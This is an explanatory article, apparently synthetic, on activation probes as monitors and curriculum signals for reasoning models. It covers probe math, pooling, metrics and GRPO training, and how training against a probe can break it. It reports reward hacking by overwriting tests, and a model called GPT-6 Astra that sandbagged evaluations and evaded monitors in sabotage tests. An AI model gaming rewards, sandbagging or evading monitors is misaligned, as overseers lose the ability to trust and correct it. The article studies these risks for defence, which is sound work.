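# Activation probes as monitors and curriculum signals for language model reasoning

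## What an activation probe is and where it can enter training or use

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate a property such as whether the answer in progress is correct, how hard the problem is, or whether the model is cheating on its task. Researchers first used probes to study image-recognition networks. Probes now also have practical uses with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A developer can use a probe as a monitor that flags behaviour for attention during training or after release. The developer can also use the probe to choose which problems the model trains on, or use its score to reward or penalise the model during training.

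Researchers disagree most about using probes in rewards, because training a model to lower a probe's score may stop the probe from detecting the unwanted behaviour without removing that behaviour. They also disagree about what probes actually detect and how low a monitor's error rate must be before anyone should rely on it.

### From activation to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for it, called an activation, that usually contains several thousand numbers. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute probabilities for the next token. The earlier activations are intermediate results that nobody looks at in ordinary use. A model that has produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning has already computed 5,000 activations at every layer, and a probe can reuse them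 with almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes perform about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, while using six orders of magnitude less computation.

The standard design is the linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps the total z = w·h + b to a number p between 0 and 1, which can be treated as a probability.

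Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of thousands, h = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6), and a probe for "this answer is correct" had w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7, and adding b gives 0.7. The probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct is sigmoid(0.7), or about 0.67.

The fitting procedure learns w and b from labelled examples. It compares each p with the label y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) using the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], and adjusts w and b to reduce the total loss. In the toy case the loss is 0.40 if the answer was correct and 1.10 if it was not. The correction to w is proportional to (y − p)h, so confident mistakes change the weights most. A cruder method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones.

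Training a probe changes only the probe's own weights. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers and blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network. They also noted that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled chains of thought to train a probe. They collected written solutions from six open reasoning models and split each one at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new approach. A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then found the intermediate answer in each piece and checked it against the true answer. Each piece provided one training example, which paired the last-layer activation at its final token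 with the label "correct" or "incorrect". Strong models get most intermediate answers right, so the team adjusted the loss to keep correct examples from dominating training.

Labelling data is the main burden of probing. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, say that probing adds no computation when the model runs but may need a lot of labelled data, whereas a developer can instruct a language model to look for a given behaviour. For rare misconduct, there may be fewer than ten positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with ten or fewer positives, probes trained on many negatives did better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. One of their two tasks was spam detection, which they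 concede is an easy concept for a modern model.

A larger network fitted to the same activations would often score higher than a linear probe, but its score would be weaker evidence of what the model already encodes, which is what a probe is meant to measure. With enough capacity and labels, a probe can learn to do the task itself and treat the activations as a scrambled copy of the input. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) traces this concern to a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. One of Alain and Bengio's experiments illustrates it. On a standard set of handwritten digits, probes near the input of a network whose weights were still random misclassified about 8% of test images, and probes on later layers misclassified 2%. Because the network had not yet been trained, the ability to recognize digits came entirely from training the probes.

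Keeping the probe linear limits how much of the task it can do by itself, but doesn't rule this out. Researchers have also become less strict about linearity. Zhang and colleagues allowed a two-layer network, though their search over designs often selected a linear one. A probe that does part of the task can still work as an alarm, but it is not adequate evidence that a model represents the correctness of its own answers.

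A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Alain and Bengio pointed out that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. But a later layer can hold that information in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, their probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. In language models, the best layer has to be found by trial. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, while Zhang and colleagues used the last layer.

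### Combining the scores of many tokens

A linear probe scores one activation at a time, but a chain of thought has thousands. Researchers use a rule called pooling to get a single result from all of them. The table applies the toy probe to a three-token text whose last token is the one already worked through.

| Token | Activation h | Score w·h + b | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.5, −0.2) | −2.2 | 0.07 |
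| 2 | (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) | 0.7 | 0.12 |

Last-token pooling keeps only the final score, 0.7, and gives p = 0.67. Mean pooling averages the three scores to 0.5 and gives p = 0.62. Maximum pooling keeps the highest score, 3.0, and gives p = 0.95. Attention pooling takes a weighted average. A second trained vector, q, gives each token a relevance score, and a softmax exponentiates these relevance scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights sum to one. With q = (1, 0, 1), this gives the weights in the table, a pooled score of 2.37 and p = 0.91.

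The same text thus scores anywhere from 0.62 to 0.95 depending on how its token scores are combined, and the differences grow with the text's length. If one token scores 3.0 and a hundred others score −2.2, the maximum is still 3.0, but the mean is about −2.15, which hides the high-scoring token.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%. A variant that took the maximum over tokens missed none, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected computes attention-weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed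 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless long prompts.

No pooling rule works best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, a property that tends to depend on the whole exchange. Mean and attention probes performed best, while last-token pooling did consistently poorly. Tillman and Mossing, using different tasks and a slightly different average, found that averaging did substantially worse than using the last token. The rule has to suit the property, because a single act of cheating may show in only a few tokens, while the difficulty of a problem may show in all of them.

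### Measuring a probe

To use a probe's score for monitoring, an operator sets a threshold and flags everything above it. For example, a monitor for cheating might score 1,000 attempts at coding problems and flag those above the threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating attempts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest attempts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The probe's recall, the share of positive cases that it flags, is 70/100, or 70%. Its false positive rate, the share of negative cases that it flags, is 45/900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both, so comparing two probes by recall makes sense only at the same false positive rate. Many papers report recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

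AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two cheating attempts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cheating attempt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

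AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when its threshold is set to keep false positives rare. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On their test datasets, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

A probe can also keep ranking problems well after its scores have shifted too far for the old threshold to work. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to a model before reinforcement learning, to separate problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, and then applied the same probe unchanged to the trained model. A score above zero was supposed to mean "derivable". In ten of the training runs, the underivable problems now averaged between +2 and +13, but the derivable ones averaged +22 or more,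 and the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. An operator would have had to raise the threshold for the probe to remain a good detector in those runs.

A probe should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by score and averaging the gaps between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, with larger bins counting for more. Zhang and colleagues mostly found calibration errors of 0.1 or less when they tested a probe on the kind of problem it had trained on. On competition mathematics, a probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers about as well as one trained on that mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, but its calibration error was 0.31 against 0.10. Poor calibration hardly matters for a use that needs only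 a ranking, such as picking the best of several attempts, but it matters a great deal for a rule like "stop when the probe's score reaches 0.9".

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many reasoning models acquire much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. In mathematics and coding, a program can judge the attempts. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes the standard scheme, in which the program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not. A persistent risk is reward hacking, in which the policy earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check, for instance by overwriting the tests that its code should pass.

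A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem the policy produces a group of rollouts. In a study of reward hacking, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used sixteen rollouts for each of sixteen problems at every training step. Each rollout gets an advantage, which measures how it did relative to its own group:

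advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes, so when a lucky guess follows bad reasoning, training reinforces the bad reasoning too.

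If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group therefore contributes nothing to the update. This is why researchers are interested in problems of medium difficulty. The algorithm usually adds a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of the starting model.

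### Where a probe can enter

A probe can enter this process at several points. The table orders them from least to most pressure on the probe, where pressure means how directly training favours a change in the probe's score.

| Entry point | What the score changes | Pressure on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Nothing in the model; people see a log or an alarm | None |
| Stop or route an answer | When the model stops reasoning, or whether a costlier check follows | None, unless someone later trains on the results |
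| Choose problems | Which problems the policy trains on | Indirect: no rollout earns more for a better score |
| Screen rollouts | Which rollouts count in the update | Mild: training never reinforces flagged rollouts, but still learns from those that escape |
| Add to the reward | The advantage of each rollout | Direct, by trial and error |
| Differentiate through the probe in the loss | The policy's weights, along the gradient of the score | Strongest: the gradient shows how to move the activations |

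The simplest active use of a probe is to stop the model's reasoning early. Zhang and colleagues ended the reasoning once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. Another use is routing, where only the doubtful cases go to a second classifier. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sent the cases in between to a language model. When they sent on about 8% of the cases, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

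When problems are selected from a fixed pool, nothing being trained can affect the probe's score, but a second model trained to generate problems comes under pressure to produce ones that score well. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains such a generator to target the learnable frontier, the problems a given model solves sometimes but not usually. It gives invalid tasks a fixed penalty and rewards valid ones with the probe's raw score. For the generator, this use of the probe belongs in the fifth row of the table.

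To compare screening with a penalty, suppose one of the two successes in the group of four is a hack that the probe flags. A penalty of 1 changes the rewards to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The hack's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58 and the honest success's rises to +1.73, so training discourages the hack. Screening removes the hack from the update. If the averages then cover only the three remaining rollouts, the honest success gets an advantage of +1.41 and the failures get −0.71, while training neither encourages nor discourages the hack.

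Wong and colleagues compared screening with two penalties, a fixed one for any rollout scoring above a threshold and a progressive one proportional to the score. They ranked the three by how much signal each gives about the monitor, with screening lowest and the progressive penalty highest, because even a slightly lower score reduces that penalty. They also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer, so the table's order is only a rough guide to the pressure in any one experiment.

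A probe's score can be a reward as well as a penalty. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find likely hallucinations in a model's text, and other probes to grade the model's attempts to fix them. The policy learns from this kind of reward by trial and error, as it does from any other.

Training can instead differentiate through the probe. The probe's score is a function of the activations, which are a function of the model's weights, so calculus gives the direction in which to change the weights to lower the score on a given text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models this way, sometimes against a fixed probe and sometimes against one refitted as the model changes. Nanda (2026) uses the same point to distinguish the last two rows in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, writing that a probe in the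 loss, unlike one in the reward, gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

### The frozen reference model

In both of those rows, it matters which model's activations the probe reads. The policy's own are the obvious choice because each rollout already produces them, but they change with every update to the policy's weights, so the score of the same text can fall. If training moved the third token's activation in the toy example from (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) to (0.7, 0.9, −0.6), the probe's output for that token would drop from 0.67 to 0.31 even though the text was unchanged. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen even when no gradient flows through the probe, because the activations still move with each update.

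Using a frozen reference model prevents this. The model is an unchanging copy, usually of the policy before training. The developer runs each finished rollout through the copy and applies the probe to the copy's activations, so the policy can change the score only by producing different text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gives this as its reason for probing a frozen model. In the toy case, the copy's score would stay at 0.67. Probing both models also lets the developer measure representation drift, which Wong and colleagues define as the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. Here the drift is 0.31 − 0.67 = −0.36.

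Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model has drawbacks. Every rollout needs a second pass through a full-sized model, which Nanda considers a significant overhead even though the pass generates no new text. The policy can also still learn to produce text that the copy's probe misjudges. Finally, the copy's activations come from the old model reading the new model's text. If training has given the policy an internal state that leaves no trace in the text, a probe on the copy can't detect it, and neither can a monitor that only reads the text. Wong and colleagues note that many earlier experiments ran their probes on a frozen copy, but they used the policy's own activations because they consider this more realistic for training at production scale.

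## The case for reading activations alongside the written reasoning

A common way to monitor a reasoning model is to have a second language model read its chain of thought and look for signs of misconduct. This requires no access to activations, and people can check each verdict against the text. But the monitor can catch only what the model writes down, and the written reasoning may leave out whatever determined the answer, or mention it long after a probe could have found it in the activations.

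### Why the text may not be enough

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 made this weakness more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, and reports that its "monitorability" is lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies the release, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

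OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it tried to make Astra evade its monitors. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks assigned by the testers. OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is weaker evidence if the monitor relied on written reasoning, because a model can also draw fewer flags by writing down less of what it is doing. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

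Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes each token through the same layers several times so the model can compute more before it writes the next word. Several AI safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning steps people cannot read at all. Such a model would still have activations that developers could try to probe, but probes built for current designs might not work on it.

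### What activations can add

A language model computes its activations from the prompt and the text so far, using fixed weights, so anyone who has the text and the weights can recompute them. A probe's advantage comes from the weights, which determine what the model is likely to write next and have already converted the text into a form that a small classifier can use. A monitor built on a different model has to estimate where the reasoning is heading from the wording alone.

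The case for reading activations is therefore strongest when the probe predicts a fact about one particular model, such as the answer it will give, and outperforms a text reader trained on the same labelled examples. Four studies have tested probes on reasoning models, and they meet these conditions to different degrees.

### Answers that appear in the activations first

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how far the written reasoning lags behind the activations in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to require several steps of reasoning.

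The team used three methods to predict the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, at successive points in each chain of thought. An attention probe read the activations up to that point and assigned a probability to each option. Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed to favour, or returned "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

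The best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted 88% of the final answers, averaged over all points in the MMLU traces. A linear probe that read one token at a time predicted 32%, little better than guessing, so only some tokens seem to carry evidence for the answer. The team also trained an attention probe on random labels and took its 28% score as a sign that the real probe was reading information already in the activations, not working out the answers itself. This control is weak because no probe could predict random labels on new questions. Better evidence is that probes of the same design mostly failed on DeepSeek-R1's first 20 or so layers and succeeded on later ones.

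On MMLU, the probe and forced answering both predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor matched them only later. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe did much better than chance even while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer poorly at first and improved at similar rates.

The team call reasoning "performative" when the text still reads like deliberation but a probe can already predict the answer from the activations. To measure this, they divided each trace into 20 equal parts and compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the text monitor rose. If the text monitor's accuracy climbs from 30% to 90% over the trace while the probe's stays at 90%, the slopes differ by 0.6. If both climb from 30% to 90%, the difference is zero.

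| Model and test | Probe against text monitor | Forced answering against text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The likely explanation is that a large model has stored the answers to many recall questions in its weights. It can retrieve such an answer while processing the question, so the chain of thought adds little. But when a question takes several steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and the model uses its own text to carry those results forward. Until it has written the intermediate steps, its activations contain no settled answer for a probe to find.

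Results from smaller models fit this explanation. The team ran the same MMLU questions on models that other developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe averaged 55% on the version with 1.5 billion parameters and 73% on the one with 32 billion, compared with 88% on DeepSeek-R1 itself. A small model can need to work through a question that a large model answers from recall. Some of the difference may come from the probes, though, since those for the 14-billion and 32-billion versions failed at many layers, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

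GPT-OSS fits the pattern less well, since its gap shrank on the harder test but only to about half its MMLU value. The probes may also introduce error, because the team trained them only on MMLU before applying them to GPQA-Diamond, where they averaged 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. However, forced answering requires no training and shows the same contrast between the tests.

The team told the text monitor not to solve the question, and to return "N/A" rather than guess too early, whereas the probe always gave its best estimate. So the gap between them measures how much the text has disclosed, as the team intended, and not how well a determined reader could predict the answer. On an easy question, a capable reader could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer by answering the question. The MMLU result therefore shows that the text is a poor guide to when the answer became available,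 but not that a developer needed activations to predict that answer.

The contrast between easy and hard questions is a good argument for monitoring both activations and written reasoning. OpenAI reports no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Those are the tasks on which Boppana and colleagues found the text least informative and the probe most accurate early in the reasoning. A plan that requires long working is harder to carry out without writing it down, so a text monitor has more to read on those tasks.

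### Whether an answer is right, and when to stop

A probe can also estimate whether an intermediate answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at these answers and found that the probes' performance varied with the kind of problem. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school mathematics, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems, 0.80 on competition problems from the AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues write that all their probes scored above 0.7, which is inconsistent with the logic-puzzle figure. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC on AIME problems exceeded 0.9, but that test had only 25 problems. Calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

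Accuracy alone is less informative. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe was 80% accurate on MATH, but 77% of the intermediate answers in its training data were correct, so labelling every answer as correct would have done nearly as well. Another probe was 83% accurate on QwQ-32B's answers to grade-school problems, but it caught very few mistakes because it labelled almost every answer as correct.

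The correctness signal was present before the model had written the answer. Zhang and colleagues applied probes at different points in the paragraphs leading up to each intermediate answer. Accuracy rose from about 65% after the first tenth of the paragraphs to 69% halfway and 79% at the end. They also trained a probe on a model with the same 8-billion-parameter architecture but no training for long reasoning. It performed much worse, even when both probes judged only final answers. They suggest that reasoning training strengthens the signal.

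The study did not include a text monitor, so it cannot show that activations predict correctness better than the written reasoning does. Part of the probe's score may also reflect how hard the problem is rather than whether the attempt succeeded. But the study does show that a probe that needs little compute can usefully predict when more reasoning is unlikely to help.

Zhang and colleagues tested this use by applying their early-stopping rule to full reasoning traces for MATH. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning when their probe's confidence in one option was high enough. Goodfire, where most of the team work, published a web summary of their study, *Reasoning Theater*, which gives results for both large models. The table's last column compares accuracy after early stopping with accuracy after the full reasoning.

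| Model | Problems | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, threshold 0.85 | MATH | 24% | 99.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, threshold 0.90 | MATH | 19% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33% | 101% |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 61% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 26% | 98% |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who also compared the probe with a rule that stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers. For about the same number of tokens, stopping with the probe reached 87.4% accuracy and the fixed rule about 82.5%, so the probe identified better places to stop. The token savings on MMLU are much larger, as one would expect if the model needs little reasoning for recall questions. Boppana and colleagues report an MMLU saving of up to 80% in their abstract, but 68% in the main text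 at a 95% confidence threshold.

Zhang and colleagues returned the intermediate answer the model had written, while Boppana and colleagues returned the option the probe predicted, which works only when the developer knows the possible answers in advance. Neither method would extend easily to a long coding task, where the model may not write anything like an intermediate answer until it has nearly finished.

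### Whether the rest of the text is idle

Even when a probe can decode an answer early, the remaining text can still change it. On one MMLU question about Python, the probe predicted the answer that would be right in an older version of the language, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the versions differ and switched to another option. Anyone who had treated the 90% prediction as final would have recorded the wrong answer.

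When DeepSeek-R1 was stopped at 95% confidence on MMLU, it lost about 3% of its accuracy, so the remaining reasoning must have corrected the answer in some cases. Goodfire accepts that it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning while confident if accuracy is the only goal, and says that "performative" does not imply deception.

Boppana and colleagues counted the steps at which the text changes course, for instance by backtracking or reconsidering. In the 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces where the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout, they found 0.020 changes of course per step, against 0.045 in the other traces. GPT-OSS showed a similar ratio, with 0.053 against 0.096. So a "wait" in the text usually goes with uncertainty in the activations, but the team could not establish which comes first. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow jumps in the probe's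 confidence, while for GPT-OSS they seemed to precede them. These results also changed with the length of the window examined.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested how much individual reasoning steps matter by deleting them. They used five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and two collections of mathematics problems, keeping only problems that a model solved with its reasoning and mostly failed without it. They split each chain of thought into sentences and searched for a minimal set of sentences that met two conditions.

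The first condition, sufficiency, is the share of five sampled completions that reach the right answer when the model sees only the chosen sentences. The second, attainability, measures how natural those sentences are as a continuation of the problem:

attainability = 1 − (P_subset − P_full) / (P_answer − P_full)

P is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. P_full is the perplexity of the whole chain of thought, and P_answer is the perplexity of a bare statement of the correct answer. The score is 1 for a subset as probable as the full chain and 0 for one as improbable as the bare answer. The team required at least 0.8 on both measures. Without the attainability requirement, a single sentence giving the answer would count as complete reasoning, since the model could copy it.

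Most sentences could be removed. When gradients were used to estimate each sentence's influence on later ones and the least influential were deleted first, between 18% and 31% of the sentences remained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the sentences by reading them, between 31% and 43% remained. Deleting sentences in random order left 22% to 33%, which was better than Gemini's ranking in every case and better than the gradients in one, although the random search had more deletions to try and took much longer to run. The gradients' advantage over random order was a few percentage points in most cases, so this part of the study is stronger evidence that Gemini's ranking is weak than that the internal signal is strong.

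The probe results are stronger. Nikankin and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to separate the sentences that survived the search from those the first stage discarded, leaving out the intermediate cases. This probe was between 80% and 84% accurate on balanced sets, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini reached at most 60% when classifying the sentences from the text. The activations for a sentence depend only on that sentence and what precedes it, so the probe could estimate a step's importance before the model wrote the steps that would use it. When the team computed activations for each sentence without the preceding text, accuracy on the larger problem collection fell to between 57% and 73%.

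In another of their experiments, they passed one model's reasoning through a different model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted which sentences were important in the first model's reasoning about as accurately as a probe on the first model itself. The second model had access only to the text, so the text must contain enough information for the task, though it is difficult to extract. Gemini had instructions but no labelled examples, whereas the probe learned from labelled sentences. ModernBERT, a smaller text model, also trained on the labels but still did worse than the probe. A large language model with the same training might close more of the gap.

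This result is encouraging for running probes on a frozen reference model, because a probe can work well on the activations of a model that did not write the text. It also means that step importance is not good evidence that the model doing the reasoning has private knowledge. The labels came partly from the model's own gradients, which could make them easier to predict from its activations, so the team ran a control with other labels.

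A removable sentence may still have affected the model's reasoning. The search deletes a sentence after the model has finished, and keeps later sentences that the deleted one may have helped to produce. For example, a false start can lead the model to the right method but be unnecessary once the method is written down. A monitor that ignored such sentences might miss the point at which a plan changed.

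### Whether the response will be unsafe

Correct answers and important steps are only indirectly relevant to misconduct. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied a more direct safety question, whether a model will comply with a harmful request. They used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and science. Such training tends to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

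The written reasoning is often ambiguous in these cases. In one example, the model wrote in its chain of thought that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, but then complied. In other cases, the reasoning contained harmful material but the model refused the request.

To label their data, Chan and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model write a final response from that point, and used an automatic judge to classify the response as safe or unsafe. The 313 requests in the StrongReject benchmark gave about 10,000 examples for the smallest model. For the probe, they took the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence, reduced it to 50 numbers with a standard compression step, and applied a linear classifier.

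They compared the probe with several text-based methods, including GPT-4.1, smaller language models, ModernBERT trained on the same labels, and the classifiers that the benchmarks supply for detecting harmful text. The main measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. PR-AUC summarises the trade-off between recall and precision over all thresholds. In the table, both measures are out of 100, and the text columns give the best result among the text-based methods tested on the full data.

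| Model and benchmark | Probe F1 | Best text F1 | Probe PR-AUC | Best text PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
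| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the highest F1 in every row. Its lead in PR-AUC was large for two of the three s1.1 models and negligible for the third, and a text classifier matched or beat it for the two R1 models. Since F1 depends on the threshold, the probe's F1 advantage on the R1 models may come partly from a better-placed threshold rather than from ranking the cases better.

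People found the task hard too. Seven computer science graduate students read the reasoning for 60 test cases. Those without training examples averaged an F1 of 57, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples averaged 52. In interviews, they said they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning, which did not predict the response. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, scored higher than both the students and GPT-4.1, which received the examples in its prompt. Chan and colleagues also looked through thousands of chains of thought and found them all in coherent English, so unreadable reasoning does not explain why the text methods failed.

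Of the four studies, this one comes closest to a fair comparison, because several text methods were trained on the same labels as the probe. But it lacks an important baseline, a large language model fine-tuned on the text. The team tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's moderation system blocked the training data.

The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. For s1.1-7B, its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the chain of thought to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues consider its predictions fairly reliable from about the halfway point, which could let a developer stop a harmful response before the model writes it. However, the score of about 50 from the request alone is close to what the text methods achieved on the same benchmark with the full reasoning. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from learning which requests this model tends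 to refuse, which is useful for prediction but does not depend on the reasoning.

The choice of measure also matters when such a probe is used as an alarm. Chan and colleagues treated "safe" as the positive class because refusals were the rarer outcome in most of their data. Their F1 scores therefore measure how well the probe finds refusals among mostly harmful responses. A deployed monitor usually has to find a few harmful responses among many harmless ones, with few false alarms.

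The written reasoning of the models in this study was a poor guide to their responses, but nobody had instructed or trained these models to evade a monitor, whereas OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to do so. The results make it plausible that a probe would catch some of what Astra's chain of thought leaves out, but testing this directly would require access to Astra's activations, which only OpenAI can provide.

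## The case for using probes to choose training problems

Probes can also save computation during training. Reinforcement learning generates many rollouts that teach the policy nothing because the problem is far too easy or far too hard. A developer can avoid some of this waste with a curriculum, a rule that decides which problems the policy trains on and when. A curriculum requires an estimate of how difficult each problem is for that policy. A probe could estimate this for existing problems, or a developer could use the probe's output to reward a second model for writing new problems of the right difficulty.

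### Why difficulty matters

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls a group of rollouts silent if they all earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The remaining probability is the chance of a mixed group:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

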